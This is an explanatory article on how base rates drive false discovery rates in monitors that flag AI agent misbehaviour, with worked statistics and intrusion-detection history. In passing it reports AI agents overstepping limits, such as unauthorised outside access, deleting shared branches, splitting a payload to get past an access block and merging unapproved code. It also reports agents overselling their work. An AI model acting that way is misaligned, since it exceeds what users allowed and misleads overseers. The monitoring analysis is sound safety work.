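# Base rates and false discovery rates in monitors that flag rare misbehaviour

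## What a monitor's error rates measure

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that examines an AI agent's behaviour and flags suspected misbehaviour. Agents take far more actions than people can check, and nearly all of those actions are harmless. A monitor that wrongly flags only a small share of the harmless actions can therefore raise more false flags than there are cases of misbehaviour. Most of its flags are then wrong, even though it rarely flags a harmless action. The severity of this problem depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined actions that are misbehaviour. The same problem arose decades ago in medical screening and computer security.

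An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions as well as writing text. A tool call is a request the agent makes to take an action, such as running a command or sending a file. A session is one continuous run on a task and usually contains many tool calls.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches exist only on a developer's own machine, while remote branches are on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select branches from the list, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, a monitor approves or blocks such a command before it runs, in place of the user. The monitor is meant to block this one because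 the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

The agent in this case need not be malicious. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it misjudges what the action will affect, it follows instructions that someone planted in a file or web page it reads, or it pursues a goal of its own. The monitor should block the action whatever the reason, and "misbehaviour" here covers all four.

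### Four outcomes

Whether the deletion is misbehaviour depends on what the user allowed. If the user had written "delete the merged branches on the server", the same command would be harmless. Counting a monitor's errors therefore requires first deciding how to read vague requests. Anthropic instructs its monitor to read them strictly, treating anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A looser reading would give the agent the benefit of the doubt, and blocking the deletion could then count as an error.

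Once that rule is in place, four things can happen. If the deletion is misbehaviour and the monitor blocks it, the block is a true positive. If the monitor lets it through, the approval is a false negative, or miss, and colleagues may lose their work. If the user asked for exactly this deletion, a block is a false positive, or false alarm, and an approval is a true negative.

Suppose a team goes back over 10,010 tool calls and decides for each one whether it was misbehaviour. The counts might look like this (invented, to keep the numbers round):

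| | Monitor flags the call | Monitor passes the call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call is misbehaviour** | 8 true positives | 2 false negatives | 10 |
| **Call is harmless** | 50 false positives | 9,950 true negatives | 10,000 |
| **Total** | 58 | 9,952 | 10,010 |

Four quantities come straight out of the table, each of them one count divided by another.

| Quantity | Count on top | Count below | Value here |
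|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | false positives (50) | all harmless calls (10,000) | 0.5% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | true positives (8) | all misbehaving calls (10) | 80% |
| Base rate (π) | misbehaving calls (10) | all calls (10,010) | 0.1% |
| Precision | true positives (8) | all flags (58) | 14% |

Many papers use "recall" or "detection rate" for the TPR, "false alarm rate" for the FPR and "prevalence" for the base rate. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is one minus the TPR, which is 20% here.

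### One set of false flags, two denominators

The same 50 false positives give two different error rates. They are 0.5% of the 10,000 harmless calls, which is the FPR, and 86% of the 58 flags, which is one minus precision. The expected value of that second share is called the false discovery rate.

Precision can also change while the FPR and TPR stay the same. If we add another 10,000 harmless calls of the same sort, the monitor will flag about 50 of them. The FPR stays at 0.5% and the TPR at 80%, but precision falls from 14% to about 7%, even though the monitor hasn't changed. This happens because the FPR and TPR are each calculated from one row of the table, while precision combines both rows and so depends on how many calls each contains.

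Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that the monitor judges correctly, is misleading when misbehaviour is rare. The monitor in the table judges 99.5% of calls correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.9%.

Published tests mostly report miss rates and false alarm rates. This is reasonable because the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is chosen by whoever assembles the test set. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors built on language models, scores each monitor by its miss rate and its false alarm rate, with lower being better for both. Neither rate is a fraction of the monitor's flags, so a reader who wants to know what share of those flags will be correct also needs a base rate from another source.

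The vocabulary slips easily. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports 100% precision for its monitor, C-Trace, on the ground that no benign dialogue triggered a verdict. That is a measurement of the FPR, which came out at zero. With no false positives at all, precision is 100% too, so the slip does no damage to the number itself. It matters when one asks what to expect in use. The test had 50 benign dialogues for each case study, and a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of benign dialogues would still get through 50 of them cleanly about one time in thirteen. Put that monitor in front of 1,000 dialogues of which one contains a violation, and it would raise about 50 false flags against at most one true one. (The paper is more careful about a neighbouring distinction. An attack on an agent is not yet a violation by the agent, so it reports separately how often the agent really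 did the forbidden thing.)

A high TPR can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor swapped one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the auto mode monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). These TPRs are calculated from dangerous commands only, so the monitor's 89% would be the same whether it blocked one harmless command in a thousand or one in three.

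The same announcement says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a denial by the monitor, and cites this as "evidence it's doing real work". This figure is a flag rate, the share of everything judged that was flagged. It could be 10% whether every denial was right or every denial was wrong, so someone has to review the denials to find out how many were right.

### What a false flag means in different monitors

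What this report calls an action-level monitor judges each tool call the agent proposes and approves or blocks it before it runs. A false positive therefore stops the agent from doing something harmless, and how much this matters depends on what happens after the block. In auto mode, the denial goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false positive leads to a single retry. The system stops the agent and turns to the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter setup for test environments, in which a monitor looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the environment. When it flags one, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a human, so a false positive ends the whole run and takes up someone's attention.

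When a monitor blocks a harmless command, the command never runs, so nobody can use the absence of damage to prove that the flag was false. To count false flags, someone has to judge from the command and the user's instructions whether each flag was correct.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes offline monitoring, in which monitors read transcripts of actions that agents have already taken and human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning. A false flag takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't stop any work. When a flag is correct, it comes too late to prevent the action, though it may still be possible to undo it.

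Offline flags often pass through several filters, so error rates also depend on the stage at which the flags are counted. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a monitor that flags about 1% of the internal traffic it reads. A second stage discards 95% of those flags, and researchers end up reading on the order of 50 transcripts a week from the whole pipeline. If the filter works well, precision should be much higher among the transcripts researchers read than among the first-stage flags. The filter also loses real cases. The first stage flagged two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the pipeline brought neither to a researcher, so both were true positives for the monitor but misses for the system as a whole.

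Human reviewers can also mislabel flags. Anthropic found that its reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Such mistakes carry over into any precision figure calculated from reviewers' verdicts.

Some monitors judge the session as a whole. The one in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reads the user's queries, the tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning, and returns a suspicion score from 1 to 10. (Scheming here means an agent covertly pursuing aims its users do not share.) Someone must choose a threshold to turn the score into a flag. If the monitor fails to produce a valid score, the procedure fills in a 5, so a malfunction would count as a flag at a threshold of 5 or lower. In one of the paper's datasets,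 the misbehaviour typically sits in a few tool calls or a short sequence of actions, so even a correct flag may cover a session made up largely of harmless calls. A false flag sends a reviewer looking for misbehaviour that is not there. The FPR for this kind of monitor is the share of harmless sessions it flags, which is not directly comparable with a share of harmless calls.

A flag is a false positive only if the transcript lacks what the monitor was meant to detect. After Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew of and no others as severe. The first scan was meant to detect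 possible internet access, so a transcript containing a web address was a correct hit even if the rest was innocent. Finding only four such incidents therefore does not mean that the scan's precision was near zero.

### The base-rate fallacy

In the earlier example of the user whose agent had a command blocked, the counts in the table give a 14% chance that the block was right. The user puts the chance at 99.5% because the monitor wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless calls.

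The user has swapped two conditional probabilities. The FPR is P(flag | harmless), the probability that the monitor flags a call given that the call is harmless. The user wants to know P(harmless | flag), the probability that a call is harmless given that the monitor flagged it. Calculating one from the other requires the base rate, and leaving it out is the base-rate fallacy. People make the same error in medical testing when they treat a positive result on an accurate test as a near-certain diagnosis of a rare disease. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes another example from Daniel Kahneman's work on judgement, in which most people guess that a shy and tidy man is a librarian, although American farmers outnumber librarians by more than eleven to one.

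Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this point to computer security. Axelsson uses "false alarm rate" for the probability of an alarm given harmless activity, and "Bayesian detection rate" for the probability of an intrusion given an alarm, which is precision. An operator can estimate the false alarm rate by running the detector on activity known to be harmless, but this test can't give the Bayesian detection rate, which also depends on how often intrusions happen.

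In 2017, according to Scientific American, police in Cardiff used face-recognition software to scan about 170,000 people around a football final. The software flagged 2,470 of them as possible matches for persons of interest, and 2,297 of those flags were false. The false flags made up 93% of all flags but affected only about 1.4% of the people scanned. The software had not broken down, but its TPR is unknown because the counts leave out any wanted people who passed the cameras without being flagged.

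Axelsson also noticed that the fallacy applies in reverse. When intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm almost always means that all is well, whatever the quality of the detector. In the table, 99.98% of the calls that the monitor passed were harmless, but this gives little assurance that the monitor works well, because 99.9% of all the calls were harmless.

The 14% figure describes a flag drawn at random from the 58, not necessarily each individual block. Scientific American makes the same point about patients. Someone who comes to a clinic with a distinctive rash and a high fever should be compared with other people who have those symptoms. The disease is far more common among them than in the general population, so a positive test is more likely to be correct. Deleting remote branches after a vague request is likewise an unusual kind of tool call, and misbehaviour is probably much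 more common among such calls than among tool calls in general.

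## How the false discovery rate depends on the base rate

If misbehaviour is more common among deletions of remote branches than among tool calls in general, a flag on such a deletion is more likely to be correct. The base rate π, the TPR and the FPR determine how much more likely it is.

### Counting the flags

Take N tool calls. A share π of them are misbehaviour, and the monitor flags a share TPR of those, which gives about π·TPR·N true flags. The other (1 − π)·N calls are harmless, and the monitor flags a share FPR of those, which gives about (1 − π)·FPR·N false flags. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the number of false flags divided by the number of all flags. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

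FDR = (1 − π)·FPR / ((1 − π)·FPR + π·TPR)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for getting from P(flag | harmless) to P(harmless | flag). To see what it implies, suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. Over 100,000 calls, the counts come out like this:

| Base rate | Misbehaving calls | True flags | False flags | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 900 | 10% |
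| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 999 | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 99% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because nearly all calls are harmless in every row, while the number of true flags falls tenfold each time. Someone who watched only the total number of flags would see it fall from 1,079 in the third row to 1,008 in the fourth, and could easily miss that misbehaviour had become ten times rarer.

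### The odds form

The same relation is easier to use with odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the true flags by the false flags gives the odds that a flagged call is misbehaviour:

odds after a flag = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

The odds that a flagged call is misbehaving are the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is 80 for this monitor (the 80% detection rate divided by the 1% false positive rate). At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 80 to 999, a probability of 7.4%. The FDR is therefore 92.6%, as shown in the third row of the table. Half of the flags are correct when one call in 81 is misbehaving, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 80 before the flag.

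A flag that is probably false can still be informative. In the last row, a flag raises the probability of misbehaviour from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 126. A reviewer would need to read about 126 flagged calls to find a real case, compared with about 10,000 calls picked at random.

At a given base rate, two monitors have the same FDR exactly when their ratios of TPR to FPR are equal. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, prove this for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. A monitor with a TPR of 8% and an FPR of 0.1% would therefore have the same FDR as the one in the table at each base rate, even though it misses 92% of misbehaviour.

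### How low the false positive rate has to be

Someone designing a monitor may want to start from an acceptable FDR, q, and work backwards. The odds that a flag is false are (1 − π)·FPR / (π·TPR), and these must not exceed q/(1 − q). Rearranging gives

FPR ≤ TPR · π/(1 − π) · q/(1 − q)

With a TPR of 80%, the highest tolerable FPRs are roughly these:

| Base rate | At most half of flags false | At most a tenth of flags false |
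|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 112,000 |

As a rule of thumb, most flags are correct only if the FPR is lower than the base rate. An FPR of 1% is ten times too high for misbehaviour that occurs once in 1,000 calls. The stricter targets are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the FPR is below 1 in 11,000, a tester would have to run about 33,000 independent harmless calls without a false flag.

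When misbehaviour is rare, lowering the FPR usually helps much more than raising the TPR, because the TPR usually has less room to improve. Doubling the TPR changes the likelihood ratio exactly as much as halving the FPR, but a monitor that already catches 80% of misbehaviour can increase its TPR by a quarter at most. With an FPR of 1% and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that increase would lower the FDR from 93% to 91%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% instead would lower the FDR to 56%, and cutting it to 0.01% would lower it to 11%. Raising the TPR can help far more if the monitor catches only 5% of misbehaviour.

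The FDR alone is a poor target. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that precision is highest when the false alarm rate goes to zero, even if the detection rate also goes to zero, although their own result about the ratio means the false alarm rate has to fall faster. A monitor that flags only the most blatant case each year may have an FDR of zero and still be useless.

### Why an unflagged call is almost always harmless

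The corresponding formula for calls that the monitor passes is

P(harmless | no flag) = (1 − π)(1 − FPR) / ((1 − π)(1 − FPR) + π(1 − TPR))

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 99.98% of unflagged cases are benign, as in the earlier example, and the figure would still be 99.91% if the monitor caught only 10% of misbehaviour. It is only a tenth of a percentage point higher for a perfect monitor than for a useless one.

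For this reason, Cárdenas and colleagues recommend leaving this number out when comparing detectors. They also object to the usual ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR, because readers cannot judge intuitively whether an FPR of 0.1% is much better than one of 0.5%. They propose plotting TPR against precision instead, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. An operator can then see what share of intrusions a setting will catch and what share of its alarms will be real.

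### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this arithmetic to an imagined computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The computers produce about a million audit records (log entries of what programs and users do) a day. Axelsson supposes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 in a million records are intrusive, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. The base rate is the same if the detector judges records in groups of ten, because two of the 100,000 groups each day are intrusions.

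| FPR | False alarms per day | Precision if TPR is 100% | Precision if TPR is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1% |

The 66%, 58% and 2% are Axelsson's own figures, and the rest follow from the same formula. (The 1999 version misprints the 66% as 0.66%.) Missing three intrusions in ten lowers precision by only 8 percentage points in the first row, while a tenfold rise in the FPR lowers it by about 50. Axelsson concludes that how well a detector suppresses false alarms limits its usefulness, and that it needs an FPR of around 1 in 100,000 events. He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more log entries and intrusions would probably not increase as fast.

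The longer 2000 article compares this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Where a test gave a range, Axelsson took the most flattering value. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour had FPRs at least ten times too high. Several systems missed the target by a factor of 10 to 1,000, which would leave only one alarm in 10 to one in 1,000 correct. Some detectors came close, including the best of those that match activity against descriptions of known attacks, but Axelsson doubted that their results would carry over to real networks. In the largest test, the attacks differed between the training data and the test data but the harmless traffic did not, so the test would not have penalised a detector with too narrow a model of normal traffic.

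### How well his assumptions hold up

Axelsson calls his base rate subjective. If the true rate were ten times higher, at twenty intrusions a day, precision at an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would rise to 95%, but at 1 in 1,000 it would still be only 17%. The exact FPR required therefore depends heavily on his estimate, but 1 in 1,000 is too high even if that estimate is ten times too low.

The one figure to compare with Axelsson's base rate comes from a 1998 test sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The test ran detectors on simulated traffic from an Air Force base. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, report 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions, or 6.5 in 100,000, which is about three times Axelsson's base rate. This is weak support, because the people who built the simulation decided how many attacks to include, and because a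 network session is not the same as ten audit records. *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness* treats the choice of unit and the base-rate fallacy as the two main obstacles to measuring detectors.

The model also has only one kind of intrusion. Real intrusions differ in how easy they are to detect, so a single TPR is an average over the mix of attacks that occurs, and a new kind of attack can change it quickly.

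The requirement of a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 depends on the assumption that a security officer can't work with alarms that are mostly false. This is the assumption with the least evidence behind it. Axelsson puts the limit at about half of alarms being false, but he found no experiments on this in computer security. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that even this limit was generous, and that most operators would have lost faith in the device before reaching it. If an officer could check 102 alarms a day to find two intrusions, a precision of 2% would be unpleasant but workable.

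### Replies from security research

Ulvila and Gaffney argue that a detector should be judged by the expected cost of its mistakes, not by its false alarm rate, and they list Axelsson's required level of false alarms among the measures they find unsatisfactory. If ignoring a real intrusion costs C times as much as responding to a false alarm, responding to an alarm is worthwhile when the odds that it is real exceed 1 to C. When C is 500, for example, an operator should respond even if only one alarm in 400 is real.

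They work this through for a detector modelled on one from the DARPA test, using that test's base rate and C = 500. The detector has five possible settings. The one with the lowest expected cost has an FPR of 15 in 100,000 and a TPR of 72%, and by the FDR formula about 76% of its alarms are false. The strictest setting has an FPR of 2 in 100,000 and a TPR of 60%, which lowers the FDR to 34%, but its expected cost is about 40% higher because it misses more intrusions.

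Ulvila and Gaffney also consider two equally good detectors whose errors are independent. They find that the best policy at this base rate is to respond when either one raises an alarm. The expected cost falls to less than a third of what it was with one detector, but the FDR rises to about 83%, because the pair produces nearly twice as many false alarms and catches only about 28% more intrusions.

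This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a high FDR makes a detector worthless. Ulvila and Gaffney (2004), in *A Decision Analysis Method for Evaluating Computer Intrusion Detection Systems*, restate the general point that a detector's value depends on costs and on how hostile its environment is, as well as on its error rates. The calculation is a less complete answer to Axelsson, because it assigns the same cost to every false alarm and assumes that someone responds to every alarm worth responding to. Axelsson's worry is that after enough false alarms the officer stops responding, even to real ones. The TPR of detector and officer together would then drop towards zero, and the calculation with a TPR of 72% would no longer apply. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how people behave when alarms are usually false, which neither side measured.

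Cárdenas and colleagues also work with expected costs, but their conclusion partly agrees with Axelsson's. As the base rate falls, the detector setting with the lowest expected cost moves towards raising no alarms. Below some base rate, the operator does best to switch the detector off, unless a missed intrusion costs far more than a false alarm. In Ulvila and Gaffney's example, with C at 500, switching it off is best when fewer than about 7 sessions in 100 million are intrusions.

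They also drop the assumption that the base rate is fixed, since attackers choose how often to attack. Attackers can also send harmless traffic designed to set off alarms, or disguise an attack so that the detector misses it. An attacker lowers precision most by attacking as rarely as the model allows, but in most practical cases raises expected cost most by attacking as often as possible. Precision can therefore fall while actual harm also falls.

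A third reply is to not act on each alarm immediately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a system in which few users are hackers, so acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. It proposes waiting for a calculated time after an alarm before acting. In simulations, a simplified version of this rule did better than common alternatives such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

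The odds form shows why more evidence about the same user can help. With a likelihood ratio of 80 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, one alarm raises the probability that the user is a hacker to 0.8%. A second alarm multiplies the odds by another 80 and brings the probability to 39%, and a third brings it to 98%. This calculation assumes the alarms are independent given whether the user is a hacker. If one harmless habit sets off all three, the second and third add little. Waiting for more alarms also gives a real intruder more time.

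None of these replies disputes the formula, but people still neglect it. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited Axelsson's argument two decades later and found that researchers still lacked a clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

### Four quantities that share a name

So far "false discovery rate" has meant the long-run share of flags that are false. Statisticians distinguish several versions of this rate, which can differ greatly for small batches of calls.

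Suppose a monitor judges a batch of calls and raises R flags, V of which are false. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, the share of that batch's flags that are false. It varies by chance from batch to batch and is unknown until someone checks the flags.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, defined the FDR as the expected value of this proportion, counting it as zero when there are no flags. They were writing about scientists who test many hypotheses at once, where a "discovery" is a test that comes out positive. They chose zero so that a procedure could guarantee to keep the FDR below a chosen limit, whatever the truth turned out to be. If there is no misbehaviour, every flag is false, and the proportion is 100% in every batch that has a flag. An average over only those batches would also be 100%, so no procedure could keep it below 10%. The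 ratio of expected false flags to expected flags has the same problem. Including the batches without flags, as zeros, makes a guarantee possible.

Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, thought this the wrong choice. If nothing real is there to find, Storey argues, the false discovery rate ought to be 100%, and nobody is interested in the cases where a test finds nothing. The positive false discovery rate, or pFDR, is the expected value of V/R over only those batches that contain at least one flag. The two are connected by

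FDR (Benjamini and Hochberg) = pFDR × P(at least one flag)

For the monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and with independent calls, they compare as follows:

| Calls in the batch | Chance of at least one flag | FDR (Benjamini and Hochberg) | pFDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 93% |
| 100 | 66% | 61% | 93% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | 93% |

A vendor could truthfully report an FDR of 10% for batches of ten calls, and a customer who checked the flags would find 93% of them false. Storey cites a published genetics paper whose authors mixed up the two quantities in this way.

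The fourth quantity is P(harmless | flag), also called the posterior probability, which is what the counting formula gives. Storey proved that it equals the pFDR under these conditions:

- Each call has the same probability π of being misbehaviour, independently of the other calls.
- The monitor's scores for harmless calls all come from one distribution, and its scores for misbehaving calls all come from another.
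- Each call's score and its true status are independent of those of every other call.
- The monitor applies the same threshold to every call, and nobody adjusts the threshold after seeing the scores.

Suppose the monitor has raised k flags. Under these conditions, each flag is false with the same probability, the posterior, regardless of what happened with the other calls. The expected number of false flags is therefore k times the posterior, and the expected fraction of flags that are false is the posterior itself. This fraction doesn't depend on k, so batch size makes no difference and the last column of the table is constant. Under the same conditions, the ratio of expected false flags to expected flags also equals the posterior.

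Calls as different as a file search and a branch deletion can still be identically distributed if each call is a random draw from one fixed mix of call types. The result then holds, but the posterior is an average over the mix and may be badly wrong for any one type.

The independence assumption is harder to relax. Even a tester who plants exactly ten misbehaving calls in a batch violates it, because once ten have turned up, the remaining calls must all be harmless. The effect is negligible in a large batch. Storey shows that the FDP, both versions of the FDR and the posterior converge as the batch grows if any dependence is weak, for instance confined to small groups of calls. In one simulation, scores were perfectly correlated within groups of ten and the posterior was 13.7%. The pFDR was 4.1% with 100 tests and 13.2% with 5,000.

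A flag usually comes with a score, and the chance that a flag is false at one exact score differs from the chance across all flags. In an example of Storey's, a fifth of the hypotheses are real effects and any score of 2.41 or more counts as a discovery. About 9% of all discoveries are false, but a discovery that scores exactly 2.41 has a 19% chance of being false. If a monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10 and flags everything from 6 upwards, its flags will probably be wrong more often at 6 than at 10, and its FDR averages over all the flagged scores.

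## What the base rate counts and how to estimate it

The calculations so far have taken the base rate as given, but someone has to estimate it. A base rate of "1 in 1,000" means little without a unit (calls or sessions), a definition of misbehaviour and a population (which agents, doing what work).

### Sessions and calls

Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is bad, every session has 50 tool calls, and 5 of the calls in a bad session are misbehaviour. A thousand sessions then contain 50,000 calls, of which 5 are bad, so the base rate is 1 in 1,000 by session and 1 in 10,000 by call. If the bad session had only one bad call, the rate by session would stay the same and the rate by call would fall to 1 in 50,000.

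The TPR and FPR must use the same unit as the base rate. The earlier monitor has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% per call, so if 1 call in 10,000 is bad, about 0.8% of its flags are correct. Using the session rate of 1 in 1,000 by mistake would give 7.4%, about nine times too high. The session rate has to be used with a TPR and FPR measured per session, which differ from the per-call rates. The monitor has 50 chances to raise a false flag in a harmless session, so the share of harmless sessions with at least one flag can be far above 1%.

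Whether a flag is correct can also depend on whether we count by run or by step. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, built a benchmark of coding-agent runs in which every rogue run is labelled with the step where the misbehaviour begins. One of the monitors they tested compares each step with 847 fixed text patterns. It flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but over three-quarters of its alerts came on harmless steps, before the agent had done anything wrong. These alerts are true positives if we count by run but false positives if we count by step.

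Some misbehaviour is visible only across a whole session. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an agent that hit an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. At one point it built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked obviously problematic. The episode counts as one bad session, but counting by call requires a rule for which steps were misbehaviour.

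### Definitions and populations

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows how much the base rate depends on the definition of misbehaviour. The study covers 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own agents. A language model judged each session for two kinds of behaviour. "Monitor evasion" means weakening the review of the agent's work without the user's permission, for example by merging unapproved code into the main branch. "Overselling" means making the work sound better to the user than it is. The judge also marked a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant or the consequences were serious.

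In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions had severe monitor evasion and 1.8% had severe overselling. The share with at least one of the two is between 1.9% and 3.7%, depending on how often they occur together. Including cases that aren't severe would give a higher rate. In one example, an agent listed a navigation link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The study counts this as overselling, calls it a close decision, and rates it not severe. The session therefore counts towards the base rate of overselling but not of severe overselling.

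The right definition of π also depends on the monitor. Most overselling happens in what the agent tells the user, so an action-level monitor usually has no tool call to block. An operator estimating how many of that monitor's blocks will be correct should exclude most overselling from π but include merging code without permission, which is a tool call.

These rates describe only the sessions the researchers happened to have. Each AI model in the study appears in a different, non-random subset of those sessions, so the researchers warn that comparisons between models are unreliable. The same caution applies to using the 1.9% rate for agents that do other work.

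### Why flags alone do not reveal the rate

An operator always knows the flag rate, which combines true and false flags:

flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The numerator is the fraction of calls flagged minus the fraction the monitor would flag if every call were harmless. The denominator is the probability that the monitor flags a bad call minus the probability that it flags a harmless one.

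The estimator works well when misbehaviour is common. If 10% of calls are bad, the monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% flags 8.9% of calls, and a small error in the assumed FPR barely changes the estimate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same monitor flags 1.008% of calls. It would flag 1.000% with no misbehaviour at all, so the operator has to estimate the base rate from a difference of 0.008 percentage points.

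Suppose a tester measured the FPR on 10,000 harmless calls. The monitor would wrongly flag about 100 of them, give or take 20, so the 95% confidence interval for the FPR would run from about 0.8% to 1.2%. That uncertainty is about 25 times as large as the difference the operator is looking for. The same flag rate of 1.008% then fits very different base rates:

| Assumed FPR | Estimated base rate |
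|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1 in 380 |
| 1.0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.2% | below zero |

A base rate can't be negative, so an estimate below zero means that the assumed FPR is too high. Measuring the FPR to within 0.008 percentage points would take about 6 million independent harmless calls from the same mix of work as the live traffic. Errors in the TPR distort the estimate much less. If the operator assumed a TPR of 80% and the true TPR were 60%, the estimate would be about a quarter too low.

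The 1.9% for severe monitor evasion is also a flag rate. A judge model marked those sessions as severe, and a second model upheld the verdict after writing the best case for the agent's innocence. If the two models together still wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions, about half of the severe cases would be false positives. The researchers added the second model and reviewed the disagreements by hand to keep that share low. This procedure removes false positives but can't recover severe cases the judge missed.

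### Misbehaviour in "benign" traffic

Measuring the FPR requires calls that really are harmless. A tester may be tempted to take a month of ordinary traffic in which nobody noticed a problem and treat all of it as benign. If a share c of that traffic is in fact misbehaviour, some of the flags that the tester counts as false are correct, and

measured FPR = FPR + c·(TPR − FPR)

If 1 call in 1,000 contains unnoticed misbehaviour, a monitor with a true FPR of 1% has a measured FPR of only 1.08%, but a much better monitor with a true FPR of 0.01% has a measured FPR of 0.09%, nine times the true value. The distortion is therefore worst for the monitors that might be good enough for rare misbehaviour, and a tester could reject one of them because of correct flags.

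The distorted FPR affects the Rogan–Gladen estimator even more. The formula then gives (π − c)/(1 − c), which is roughly the base rate in live traffic minus the base rate in the supposedly benign sample. If the tester drew the sample from the same traffic, the two rates are equal and the estimate is zero, however much misbehaviour there is.

The remedy is for reviewers to read the monitor's flags on the benign sample and remove the correct ones. Misbehaviour that the monitor misses can stay in the sample, because it makes the count of harmless calls only very slightly too large. Reviewers have to recognise the correct flags, which Anthropic's reviewers did not always do.

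### Reviewing flags and auditing the rest

Reading flags is also a better way to estimate the base rate than counting them. If 100 of a million calls are misbehaviour, the monitor raises about 10,080 flags, of which 80 are correct. Reviewers who read all of these flags learn, without needing to know the FPR, that at least 80 of the million calls were misbehaviour. Reading a random tenth of the flags would turn up about 8 correct ones, which gives a rougher estimate with a tenth of the work.

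The 80 correct flags are a minimum count of the bad calls, because the monitor also missed some. Dividing by the TPR gives an estimate of the total, 80/0.8 = 100. But the 80% comes from tests on planted misbehaviour, and the monitor may do worse on misbehaviour that nobody planted. If it catches only 10% of that, the same 80 correct flags imply 800 bad calls.

To learn about misses, someone has to audit calls that the monitor did not flag. Most of these audits will find nothing, but that result still puts an upper bound on the rate of bad calls. If a share p of the calls are bad, the probability that n randomly chosen calls include no bad one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n (the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3). An auditor who finds no bad calls among n random ones can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as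 the rule of three. Finding none in 3,000 calls gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 calls. The earlier figure of 33,000 harmless calls to verify an FPR of 1 in 11,000 comes from the same rule.

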